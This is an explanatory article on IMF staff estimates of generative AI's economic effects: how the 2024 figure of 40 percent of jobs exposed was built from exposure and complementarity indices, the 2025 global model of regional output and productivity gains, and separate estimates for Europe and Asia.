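# IMF estimates of generative AI's effects on global output and productivity

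## The 2024 estimate that 40 percent of jobs are exposed to AI

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of about 190 member countries, monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble. Since January 2024, its economists have published estimates of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), including generative AI, which produces text and images. They estimate how many jobs AI affects, how much it could add to production, and which countries stand to gain. In the first and best-known of these estimates, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gen-AI* that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI.

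*Gen-AI*, the source of the 40 percent estimate, is a Staff Discussion Note by eight economists. The IMF publishes such notes to invite comment and debate, with a notice that the views are the authors' and may not be those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. IMF working papers, which describe research in progress, carry the same notice. IMF leaders nevertheless now quote the 40 percent estimate simply as IMF research. The World Economic Outlook (WEO) is the staff's main forecast report, published every April and October with updates in between. Its central forecast, the baseline, is the closest thing to an official IMF view of where growth is heading.

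Output is gross domestic product adjusted for inflation, the value of what an economy produces. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Output can grow faster than TFP, for instance when firms install more machines. Economists state AI's effect on either quantity as a level or as a growth rate. A level effect is how much higher the quantity is at a stated date than it would have been without AI, in percent. A growth effect is how much AI adds to the yearly growth rate, in percentage points. A level effect of 4 percent after ten years is equivalent to a growth effect of about 0.4 points a year, since 1.004 to the tenth power is about 1.04. Later IMF staff estimates for the world, including a 2025 global model, run from roughly 1 to 4 percent over ten years. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), wrote in *The World Can’t Afford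 to Get AI Wrong* of perhaps half a point a year, which would compound to about 5 percent over ten years.

The 40 percent figure is a share of jobs, not a level effect or a growth effect. Its meaning depends on the criteria for classifying a job as exposed.

### How the index scores a job

Exposure, in this literature, is how far the abilities a job needs overlap with what AI can do. It does not indicate whether the worker gains or loses. Cazzaniga and colleagues took their measure from *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021), which compared ten applications of AI with 52 human abilities. The applications were abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and the recognition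 of instrumental music. The abilities, which range from oral comprehension to finger dexterity, are those that O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses to describe each job.

Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform then rated how closely each application relates to each ability, which gave every pair a score between 0 and 1. Adding the ten scores for ability j gives that ability's exposure, Aⱼ. The exposure of occupation k is a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

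AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

AIOE stands for AI Occupational Exposure. Lⱼₖ is the prevalence of the ability in the occupation and Iⱼₖ is its importance, both from O*NET. Felten and colleagues use the denominator to adjust for the breadth of abilities a job requires. Without this adjustment, surgeons would have the third-highest score, because they need so many abilities of every kind. They instead rank 387th of 774 occupations, while physicists, who use a narrower and mostly cognitive set, rank 61st.

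Judges rank sixth on this index and procurement clerks seventh. By design, the index does not measure whether AI would help either of them or take over their work. In the IMF working paper *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) added a second score to separate such cases. This score, called potential complementarity (θ), measures how likely AI is to assist workers in an exposed job rather than replace them. They chose 11 of O*NET's 57 "work contexts", such as public speaking, responsibility for others' health, the consequences of errors and the degree of automation. They grouped these into five components and added a sixth, the amount of education and training the job requires. θ is the simple average of the six, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

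A judge and a telemarketer show how the two scores combine. Both jobs consist largely of handling language, and both lie well above the middle of the exposure ranking. Their θ differs. A judge's mistakes have grave consequences, the job takes long training, and societies are unlikely to hand rulings to an unsupervised machine, so θ is high. A telemarketer describes products and records customer data, which software can do alone, so θ is low. The adjusted score is then:

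C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ))

The lowest θ, 0.31, belongs to hand cutters and trimmers, and the highest, 0.78, to oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The median is 0.58. An occupation at the minimum therefore keeps its full exposure score, one at the median keeps 73 percent of it, and one at the maximum keeps 53 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge and the telemarketer both start from an exposure of 0.9 and have θ of 0.70 and 0.45. The judge's adjusted score falls to 0.55 and the telemarketer's only to 0.77. (The 2024 note reprints the formula with misplaced brackets; this is the 2023 original.)

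### Where the 40 percent comes from

Cazzaniga and colleagues based the headline estimate on categories of occupations, not on the adjusted score. An occupation has high exposure if its AIOE is above that of the median occupation, and high complementarity if its θ is above the median θ. Judges have high exposure and high complementarity, telemarketers have high exposure and low complementarity, and dishwashers have low exposure. The researchers then counted the people working in each category, using employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. They describe a sample of 142 countries, but the averages by country group use 125 of them, weighted by working-age population.

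| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity (% of jobs) | High exposure, low complementarity (% of jobs) | All high exposure (% of jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging market economies | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but a larger share of those jobs have low complementarity with AI, as telemarketing does. In low-income countries, 26 percent of all jobs are highly exposed and 18 percent are both highly exposed and low in complementarity, compared with 60 and 33 percent in advanced economies. Among individual low-income countries, the share of jobs with high exposure and low complementarity ranges from 1.4 to 33 percent.

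Because the cutoff is the median, half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition, and the estimate measures only the share of workers in that half. If workers were spread evenly across occupations, every country's share would be 50 percent. Advanced economies have higher shares because they employ many professionals, managers and clerks. India's share is 26 percent because so many of its workers farm or do manual jobs. The 40 percent figure is therefore relative and does not measure progress in AI. If AI became twice as good at every ability, every occupation's score would double along with the median, and the estimate would still be 40 percent.

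A different cutoff for high exposure would have changed the headline figure. The note sets the cutoff at the median occupation, which puts almost 70 percent of British workers, almost 60 percent of Americans and 41 percent of Brazilians above it. In the working paper's data, if only the top fifth of occupations count, the shares are 40 percent, almost 30 percent and less than 15 percent, respectively. When the note models the British economy, it uses a third cutoff, the top 30 percent. The distinctions are fine enough that the working paper classifies surgeons as having low exposure, while the note gives them as a typical highly exposed job. Felten and colleagues put surgeons at the 52nd percentile, practically on the median.

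In October 2023, Pizzinelli and four colleagues warned that the exposure index only ranks occupations against one another and is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the total number of exposed workers. All five were among the eight people who wrote the note that gave such a figure three months later. The body of the note repeats the warning that its measures are relative, but the summary gives the percentages without it.

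### Who holds the exposed jobs

To compare workers within countries, both papers use surveys of individual workers in Britain, the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Women are more exposed than men in every country except India, where many women farm. In the United States, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men work in highly exposed occupations; in Brazil, the shares are 52 and 32 percent. Women's exposed jobs are split about evenly between high and low complementarity, so the note interprets women's higher exposure as both a greater risk and a greater opportunity.

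Graduates are even more exposed. In most of the six countries, about 90 percent of them hold highly exposed jobs, but many of these jobs, like a judge's, have high complementarity, meaning that AI is more likely to help the worker than replace them. In Britain, just over half of graduates work in such jobs, against 17 percent of people who left education after middle school. The gap is much narrower for highly exposed jobs with low complementarity, which employ 36 percent of graduates and 26 percent of the less educated group. Similarly, the risk of displacement is spread fairly evenly across income levels, while the potential to benefit from AI is concentrated among high earners.

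Exposure to AI follows no common pattern by age. The concern about older workers comes from separate evidence on how people in Britain and Brazil have changed jobs in the past. After losing a job, older workers were less likely than younger ones to be back in work a year later. Graduates moved more easily. More than a third of those who left a low-complementarity job for a different kind of occupation went to a high-complementarity one, typically in their twenties and thirties. The authors infer that if clerical jobs are the first step in a professional career, a fall in demand for clerks would make it harder for young graduates to get started.

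### Output, wages and inequality in the note's model

A count of exposed jobs does not give a figure for output, so the note adds a model calibrated to the United Kingdom. In the model, AI moves tasks from workers to capital, shifts demand towards occupations with high complementarity, and may raise productivity across the economy. The results are scenarios that show what would follow if the stated assumptions held. All of them assume that labour's share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in Britain between 1980 and 2014.

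With low complementarity, output rises by almost 10 percent. Wage inequality falls because well-paid workers are more exposed and lose more tasks. With high complementarity, output rises by about the same amount, but the total income of low earners falls by 2 percent while that of top earners rises by almost 8 percent. The last scenario adds a productivity boost to high complementarity. Output then rises by 16 percent and TFP by almost 4 percent, and incomes rise for everyone, from 2 percent for low earners to almost 14 percent for high earners. Wealth inequality increases in every scenario because the returns to capital rise and the rich own most of the capital.

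If the whole 16 percent arrived within ten years, it would add about 1.5 points to growth each year, several times what IMF staff later estimated for the world. The assumptions explain much of this. The model assumes that the UK, where exposure is unusually high, adopts AI to its maximum potential. The authors also chose the productivity boost as an input to the model. They set it to raise workers' productivity growth by close to 1.5 points a year for a decade, a value at the lower end of the firm-level studies they cite. TFP accounts for only a quarter of the rise in output, and most of the rest comes from additional capital, which requires investment. The figures are more useful for comparing the scenarios than for estimating how much AI will add to British output.

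The note also includes the AI Preparedness Index, the IMF's score of how ready a country is to adopt AI. It averages four components with equal weight: digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, human capital and labour-market policy, and regulation and ethics. Each component is an average of indicators, rescaled so that the weakest country scores 0 and the strongest 1. Rich countries generally score higher, and low-income countries trail on all four components. The authors chose the indicators from studies of how earlier technologies spread, and concede that nobody yet knows what economy-wide use of AI requires of institutions. The index is not used to calculate the 40 percent figure, but the IMF's later work uses it to estimate how far each country can turn exposure into output.

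### What the headline leaves out

The count of exposed jobs does not include the cost of running AI, or whether and how fast firms adopt it. It is also not a forecast of job losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes the same point about its own classification of occupations, published in August 2026, which combines the Felten index with four other sources. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a high rating does not mean that employment will decline, and a low rating does not mean that an occupation is safe.

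The index also relies on dated information about AI's abilities. Felten and colleagues used occupational data from 2020 and a list of applications drawn up before chatbots were in general use. BLS notes that none of its three theoretical measures assumes AI more capable than that of mid-2023. This affects which jobs count as exposed more than it affects the 40 percent figure, because a median cutoff ignores any improvement that raises all occupations' scores equally. For example, the index leaves out robotics, and AI that could control capable machines would move manual jobs up the ranking. However, Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the index correlates positively with a version restricted to language models and with most rival measures, so the ranking does not depend solely on the ten applications chosen.

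Complementarity (θ) is the weaker half of the measure. It rests on Pizzinelli and colleagues' judgement of which tasks societies will refuse to leave to machines, and they acknowledge that this could change as AI becomes more accurate and more trusted. Across occupations, exposure and θ have a weak positive correlation of 0.17, but the correlation falls to −0.21 when they leave out the component for education and training. The reassuring idea that AI will assist the professionals who are exposed to it therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people with long training will find it easier to work AI into their jobs. That assumption may well be right, but Pizzinelli and colleagues argue for it without testing it.

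The estimate also assumes that a job involves the same tasks everywhere. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), a working paper that adjusts exposure for the tasks people in each country do at work, finds workers in low-income countries about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. A clerk in a poor country, for example, may hardly use a computer. The note's 26 percent for low-income countries is therefore probably too high, at least for the near future. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), an ILO paper, also finds that developing economies are less exposed to automation, but that their potential for AI to assist with tasks is comparable to that of advanced economies. The IMF note instead puts the share of jobs with that potential at 8 percent in low-income countries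 and 27 percent in advanced economies.

### Public statements and the labour market in 2026

IMF leaders have used stronger words than "exposed", and even the note's own summary describes advanced economies as "at greater risk" in the sentence that gives the 40 percent. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026), Georgieva said of AI, "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless." She also warned that it could tilt the economy away from labour and towards capital. *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026) quotes her concern that young people will end up as baristas. Days later, she said that about 10 percent of jobs might be transformed or newly created, that repetitive work will go, and that "the net impact is positive", though the new service jobs pay little (Kurtenbach,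 *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, 2026).

The 40 percent estimate cannot support Georgieva's prediction of a tsunami, because its method does not model change over time. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the size of each sector and the tasks of each occupation fixed, so the exposure results apply to the short and medium term. They also treat everyone in an occupation alike and ignore trade and other links between countries. The count leaves out new kinds of work that AI may create. Georgieva may still be right, but her prediction has to rest on other evidence, some of which was available by late 2026.

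Georgieva wrote on 15 October 2026 that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". In the same article, she cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers fell by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations but grew for people who can use AI. Both statements can be true, because demand for new workers can drop for some time before total employment does, and losses in one group of occupations may not show up in a national total.

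A lasting drop in hiring would first hurt young graduates trying to start careers, a group whose prospects were a concern in the 2024 note. A count of exposed jobs would not show this harm because it covers only people who already have work.

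## The 2025 global model of gains in rich and poor countries

In *The Global Impact of AI* (April 2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and five other IMF economists used the share of jobs exposed to AI to estimate its effect on world output. They estimated that AI would raise output by 1.3 percent over ten years if productivity gains are low and by nearly 4 percent if they are high. The United States gains about twice as much as low-income countries. All of these figures are level effects from scenarios in which the economists assumed the size of the productivity gain and used a model to calculate its consequences.

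### How each region gets its productivity gain

A region's gain depends on three inputs. Exposure is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations, which Cerutti and colleagues count as in the 2024 note, but separately for each sector. Preparedness is the region's average score on the AI Preparedness Index. Access is the availability of chips, data centres and data, and equals 1 where nothing restricts it. The authors start from a TFP gain in a benchmark country and rescale it for every other region:

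Regional TFP gain = benchmark TFP gain × (regional preparedness × regional exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × regional access

The paper then divides each region's gain among three sectors in proportion to their exposure to AI. The non-traded sector is mostly construction and services such as education and health care. The traded sector includes farming, mining and most manufacturing. The AI-intensive sector contains the traded industries with the highest exposure, such as finance, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals.

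In the non-traded sector, for example, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries, while preparedness is 0.77 and 0.35. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives 0.52 and 0.16, so low-income countries get about a third of the American productivity gain. Low preparedness explains more of this gap than low exposure does. In the traded sector, where many of their workers farm, low-income countries get less than a fifth of the American gain. China is nearly as well prepared as Europe, but its AI-intensive industries have the lowest exposure of any region's, at 0.58. Cerutti and colleagues note that a count of exposed jobs may understate China's gain if AI also improves the robots and machines in its factories.

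The formula makes the gain exactly proportional to preparedness, so a country with half the score gets half the gain. The paper cites research that links preparedness to technology adoption, but the exact proportion is the paper's own assumption.

### Where the assumed gain comes from

Many estimates of AI's effect on TFP use a formula from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024:

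TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth handing to AI × average cost saving

If AI cuts costs by a tenth in tasks that make up a tenth of the economy, TFP rises by about 1 percent. Acemoglu estimates that 20 percent of tasks, measured by wages, are exposed to AI and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of these within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He uses early experiments to estimate a 27 percent saving in labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so this saving must be multiplied by labour's share of the cost, which his result implies is about 0.57. This gives a TFP gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same framework with an exposed share of 60 percent, a profitable share of 50 percent and a labour saving of 40 percent. Their median estimate is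 6.8 percent.

Cerutti and colleagues discuss both estimates but base their own on simulations of the British economy in the 2024 note and in Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli's *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025). In those simulations, British TFP rises by 1.3 to 3.4 percent over ten years. Cerutti and colleagues rescale these gains for exposure and preparedness to get 1.5 and 4.3 percent for the United States, which they use as benchmarks for their low and high scenarios.

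The task formula roughly explains the low figure. As in the 2024 note, Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will raise capital's share of British income by 5.5 percentage points. They also assume that the affected tasks cost 30 percent more with labour than with capital, a saving of 26 percent in the logarithms the model uses. Multiplying 5.5 percent by 26 percent gives 1.4 percent, the TFP gain they report.

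| Estimate | Share of tasks that AI changes | Cost saving on those tasks | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 4.6% | 15% (27% × 0.57) | 0.7% |
| Rockall and colleagues, United Kingdom | 5.5% | 26% | 1.4% |
| Aghion and Bunel, United States | 30% | 23% (40% × 0.57) | 6.8% |

The British model's share of tasks is close to Acemoglu's, so most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the cost saving. Acemoglu applies his saving only to the labour in a task, while in the British model capital takes over the whole task. Cerutti and colleagues instead attribute the difference to Acemoglu's small share of tasks. The footnote in which they do so gives his profitable share as 50 percent, but another of their footnotes gives the correct figure of 23 percent. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is much higher, mainly because they expect AI to change more than six times as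 many tasks as Acemoglu does.

The high benchmark has a weaker basis because it appears to come from the most favourable scenario in the 2024 note, where the productivity boost is an assumed input. It is roughly in line with history, though. Cerutti and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology added 0.47 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1995 and 2006, and their high scenario adds slightly less.

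The timing of the gain is also an assumption. Rockall and colleagues compare the British economy before and after it has adjusted to AI, and they date the change from 2014 to 2048. In the global model, the gain arrives within ten years, and three-quarters of it within five. Spread over 34 years, the gain in the low benchmark would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, less than Acemoglu's estimate.

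Other omissions probably make the figures too low. Rockall and colleagues leave out new products and occupations, and acknowledge that this may understate the benefits to workers. The global model also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while it was spreading, and with inventions whose effects on growth last longer. They regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, argues that even a modest shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth. If so, an estimate that includes only a one-off rise in the level of TFP would leave out most of the benefit.

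The evidence on cost savings is also old. Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent comes from 2023 studies of writing, customer support and programming, which tested AI far weaker than that of late 2026. On the other hand, firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, which can slow productivity growth at first, as it did when factories changed from steam to electricity. The global model does not include this slowdown. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), forecasts differ most on the share of tasks, the rate of adoption and complementary investment. The task formula has no separate term for that investment.

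### From productivity to output

Cerutti and colleagues feed the regional productivity gains into the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model, a multi-sector dynamic general equilibrium model. Its equations describe how households, firms and governments respond to one another over time until supply equals demand in every market. The model links the regions through trade and lending. In the first scenarios, every region has full access to AI.

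| Gain after ten years, full access | High productivity growth (%) | Low productivity growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| World TFP | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| World output | nearly 4 | 1.3 |
| Output: United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Output: other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Output: European Union and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Output: China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Output: emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
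| Output: emerging markets in Asia, including Russia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Output: low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Output: rest of the world | 2.2 | 0.7 |

(The paper's introduction gives 5.6 and 1.9 percent for the United States; these are the figures from its results.)

Output rises more than TFP because higher productivity makes capital more profitable. Firms buy more machines, buildings and software until the return on new capital falls back to normal, and the added capital raises output further. In a textbook model, the rise in output is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. If that share is 0.6, the rule gives 2.4/0.6 = 4.0 percent for the high scenario and 0.8/0.6 = 1.3 percent for the low one.

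This rule is a check on the results, not the paper's method, and it fits less closely in other cases. In the high scenario, world TFP is up 1.8 percent after five years. The rule implies a 3.0 percent gain in output, but the model gives 2.4 percent, as one would expect while firms are still adding capital. For the United States after ten years, the rule gives 7.2 percent and the model gives 5.4 percent.

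In the British model, a TFP gain of 1.4 percent raises output by 10.6 percent, far more than a similar gain does in the global model, because shifting tasks from workers to capital requires much more capital. Cerutti and colleagues borrow the TFP gain but leave out this shift. That is probably the main reason IMF staff reported output gains of 10 to 16 percent for Britain in 2024, but no more than 4.7 percent a year later for the group of countries that includes Britain.

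Leaving out the shift also limits the global model's usefulness for studying jobs. The model has no unemployment, and workers move freely between sectors, so it cannot show whether AI makes it harder for young graduates to find a first job. Inflation in the model rises modestly at first, because people who expect higher incomes spend more before production has caught up, and later falls as supply grows.

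### Restricted access and better preparedness

Two further scenarios, both with high productivity growth, change the conditions in poorer countries. In the first, export controls or shortages of chips and data cut access to 0.5 in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. This halves their productivity gains and lowers their output gains by about 1 percentage point on average. Low-income countries would gain roughly 1.7 percent instead of 2.7 percent, and the American gain would be more than three times theirs, up from twice. Emerging markets lose more than low-income countries because they are better placed to use AI.

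Halving the productivity gain therefore removes well under half of the output gain in low-income countries. If the other half of the productivity gain adds another point, about 0.7 points of their output gain must come from something else, presumably trade with countries that AI has made richer. This would help explain how they get half the American output gain from a third or less of the American productivity gain.

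The value of 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate of the effect of export controls. Cerutti and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced language model at relatively low cost, as a sign that countries without the best chips may still catch up.

The second scenario restores full access and raises preparedness in each poorer region to the level of the best-prepared country in its group. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.63 in emerging Asia, from 0.50 to 0.59 in the other emerging markets, and from 0.38 to 0.48 in low-income countries (elsewhere, the paper gives the starting score for low-income countries as 0.35). World output rises only slightly, and large gaps between regions remain. The formula makes productivity gains proportional to preparedness, so these gains grow by 18 to 26 percent. If output gains grew at the same rate, low-income countries would gain about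 3.4 percent instead of 2.7, closing roughly a quarter of their gap with the United States, though this estimate is generous if part of their gain comes from abroad.

Reforms may matter more than this in a model where firms choose whether to adopt AI. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 IMF staff paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues, found that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together increase Britain's output gains by two-thirds. But Britain is already one of the best-prepared countries, and a low-income country would also have to build much of its digital infrastructure.

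### Why rich countries' currencies fall

Faster productivity growth usually makes a country more expensive relative to others, which economists call a real appreciation of its currency. The standard explanation is the Balassa-Samuelson effect. If a country's car factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages while still selling at world prices. Hairdressers and schools then have to raise pay to keep their staff, but they are no more productive than before, so they charge more. The country's price level therefore rises relative to prices abroad.

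In the IMF's scenarios, AI has the opposite effect because so much of the gain is in services that countries do not trade. If schools and hospitals become more productive, for example, their services become cheaper relative to other goods, which lowers the country's overall price level. But wages rise across the economy, including for exporters' workers, so the currency has to fall further to keep exports competitive. Cerutti and colleagues call this an inverse Balassa-Samuelson effect.

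As a result, the dollar and other rich countries' currencies depreciate modestly in real terms, with the largest falls against the currencies of emerging markets and low-income countries. The weaker dollar makes American exports cheaper and imports more expensive, so the US current account, which is mainly the balance of trade, improves even though the investment boom increases imports.

This finding depends heavily on how industries are sorted into traded and non-traded sectors. Finance, software and professional services, which are among the most exposed industries, count as traded. The output-weighted average exposure is 0.64 in the two American traded sectors, barely below the 0.67 in the non-traded sector. If AI helped software firms and banks somewhat more than the exposure scores imply, or hospitals somewhat less, productivity would rise faster in the traded sectors and the usual effect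 would push the dollar up.

### A test with data from 2023

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, used growth data to examine whether rich countries gain more from AI. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) studied 16 industries in 56 economies, 29 of them advanced. They asked whether industries with high exposure to AI grew faster between 2022 and 2023 in countries that were better prepared for it. They compared industries within each country and accounted for differences in average growth between countries and between industries.

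When preparedness was one standard deviation higher, highly exposed industries such as finance gained about 2 percentage points of annual growth relative to the least exposed, such as farming. The result held after accounting for industrial robots. The paper then used each country's mix of industries to estimate how an equal increase in preparedness would affect its total growth. Compared with Cambodia, where the effect was smallest, the effect was about 0.6 percentage points larger in advanced economies and about 0.4 points larger in emerging and developing economies.

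This agrees with the direction of the IMF's result, but the evidence is weak. ChatGPT had been public for only about a year by the end of 2023, and a McKinsey survey in April 2023 found a third of companies regularly using generative AI in at least one part of the business. A 2-point difference in growth is very large for so little use. Well-prepared countries are also richer and have better institutions, which may have helped their banks and professional firms regardless of AI. Running the same comparison on years before ChatGPT would help separate these explanations, but Gambacorta and colleagues use growth from a single year.

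The test is also less independent than it looks, because it uses the IMF's own preparedness index and an exposure measure built on the Felten index. It applies American exposure scores to every country, although workers in the same occupation do different tasks in poorer countries. The country estimates are based on the same increase in preparedness everywhere, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.4 points reflects only differences in the countries' industries. The BIS also counts Hong Kong and Singapore as emerging economies, whereas Cerutti and colleagues count both as advanced. These two economies have some of the largest estimated effects, so using the IMF's grouping would widen the gap.

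## Estimates for Europe, Asia and sub-Saharan Africa

The global model applies one formula to every region, but IMF economists who specialise in Europe, Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have made separate estimates that take more account of local wages, industries and infrastructure. These estimates use different measures and periods: TFP over five years for Europe, yearly growth for Asia, and output over ten years for sub-Saharan Africa.

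### Europe: about 1 percent over five years

Using Acemoglu's task formula, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* that AI would raise TFP by about 1.1 percent over five years across 31 European countries. With all of Acemoglu's own inputs, Europe would gain close to 0.8 percent, slightly more than the 0.7 percent he found for the United States. Europe's mix of industries therefore does not lower the average estimate, although it does lower the estimates for poorer countries.

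Misch and colleagues kept Acemoglu's 27 percent saving in labour costs but changed the other two inputs. They counted more tasks as exposed, using a measure that includes any task AI could do in half the time or less, with some allowance for future software. They also lowered the share of exposed tasks worth handing to AI from 23 to 18 percent, because European wages are lower than American ones, so firms save less by automating.

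They estimated the effect of wages on AI adoption by comparing European countries and industries in 2023, when only about 8 percent of firms used any AI. The share of firms using AI was about half a percentage point higher for each extra euro of hourly pay. They put American pay about €9.60 an hour above European pay, which gives the 5-point difference in adoption.

The formula does not specify how long the gain takes. Acemoglu assumed ten years, while Misch and colleagues chose five because they expect both AI's abilities and its adoption to change over a longer period. Their estimate adds about 0.22 percentage points a year to TFP growth, three times Acemoglu's 0.07. The shorter period explains more of this difference than the larger gain does.

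Gains vary widely between countries. In the preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2 percent, more than four times as much as Romania. Differences in adoption, which depend on wages, explain most of the variation, and the mix of industries explains most of the rest. Luxembourg has both high wages and a large financial sector. Misch and colleagues created 44 scenarios by combining 11 measures of exposure with four sets of adoption rates. Across these, Norway's gain ranges from almost nothing to 5.1 percent. The middle half of the results runs from 0.8 to 2.95 percent for Luxembourg and from 0.3 to 0.7 percent for Romania.

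This method and the global model both predict larger gains for rich countries, but for different reasons. In the global model, better training and digital infrastructure directly raise a country's gain. Misch and colleagues found that wages predicted adoption better than computer use or workers' education. If they are right, Romania could improve its preparedness score considerably and still adopt AI slowly, because its wages would remain low.

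The adoption rate is probably too low now. The original 23 percent comes from a study of firms running their own computer vision systems, which cost the median firm 2 to 3 million dollars. Misch and colleagues acknowledge that adoption in the United States could reach about 80 percent if AI became much cheaper, for example because firms could buy it as a service, as many now do. A proportional increase in Europe would raise the gain from 1.1 to nearly 4 percent.

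The 1.1 percent estimate does not account for regulation, which could reduce the gain. Misch and colleagues calculated the reduction by assuming that regulation halves exposure to AI in the tasks, occupations and industries it affects. Under this assumption, licensing rules for professions and the EU's AI Act would each cut the gain by around 15 percent, and data privacy laws would cut it by 10 percent. Together they would cut it by over 30 percent, to roughly 0.75 percent. The calculation leaves out the benefits of the rules.

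In September 2026, the IMF gave EU finance ministers a paper, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy*, for their informal meeting in Dublin. Its figure of around 1 percent over five years comes from Misch and colleagues, so it is not a separate estimate. The paper urges governments to complete the single market, deepen capital markets, retrain workers and connect national electricity grids, but it does not estimate what these reforms would add.

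Misch and his co-authors made a similar case in an IMF blog post, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025). For example, a unified market would let AI companies spread their costs over more customers. According to the post, AI could in the long run add about 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth by helping to produce new commercial knowledge. For Europe, they predict only that the gain could be smaller but still substantial. The two-thirds increase that IMF staff expect from reform in Britain may not apply to Romania.

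### Asia: 0.2 to 1 percentage point a year

Krishna Srinivasan, director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, estimated in the IMF's magazine that AI and "related technologies" could raise Asia's yearly growth by 0.2 to 1 percentage point through higher productivity (*Asia's New Growth Challenge*, 2026). He attributed the upper figure to "model-based analysis" but did not name the model or say how many years the extra growth would last.

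The upper end applies to countries with skilled workers, plenty of capital and capable institutions, which can adopt AI early. Srinivasan cites Japan and Korea as examples of well-prepared economies. He does not explain the lower end. It probably describes poorer countries, which he expects to adopt AI later, or a case in which AI raises productivity less.

The upper figure may come from a working paper published a month earlier, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026). The paper uses an overlapping generations model, which includes people of different ages, so the effects on young and old can differ. In the model, well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI first and grow faster immediately. Emerging and developing economies adopt it later, and their growth initially slows because capital becomes more expensive, a problem Srinivasan also warns about. Within countries,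 older households gain more because they own more assets, while young people depend on wages.

It is unclear how much of the range is due to AI alone. Srinivasan's article also discusses robotics, digital payments, digital identity systems and online tax collection, but he does not say which of them count as "related technologies". Elsewhere in the article, he attributes the full 1 point to AI. *Shaping Asia's Future*, an IMF speech from March 2026, gives a maximum of 0.8 points. Misch and colleagues cite the same maximum from IMF work published in 2024, so that number may not be specific to Asia.

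Ten years of the extra growth would raise output by 2 percent at the bottom of the range and by more than 10 percent at the top. The global model's high scenario gives 3.0 percent for emerging Asia and 4.7 percent for the group of advanced economies that includes Japan and Korea. The 1-point figure has no published calculation behind it, so it is best treated as an upper limit for a few countries.

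Srinivasan compares these gains with the effect of ageing, which he expects to subtract about 0.3 points a year from growth by 2050. That loss is larger than a gain of 0.2 points but only about a third of a gain of 1 point. Closer trade ties could add another 0.1 to 0.3 points. The ageing figure is for the whole region and the 1 point is for the best-prepared countries, so subtracting one from the other does not give a forecast for either. Japan and Korea probably lose more than 0.3 points because their workforces are already shrinking. Anand, Noureldin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *South Korea's Rapid Aging Doesn’t Have to Be Economic Destiny* that AI, combined with higher labour force participation and a better allocation of resources, could more than offset the effect of ageing in Korea.

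Asia also profits from making the hardware that AI runs on. Srinivasan describes new semiconductor and electronics plants near Ho Chi Minh City that supply global technology companies. When such a plant sells parts for an American data centre, Vietnam's output rises even if no Vietnamese firm uses AI. These sales depend on how long technology companies keep building data centres. The range of 0.2 to 1 point covers productivity gains, so growth from the export boom would be additional.

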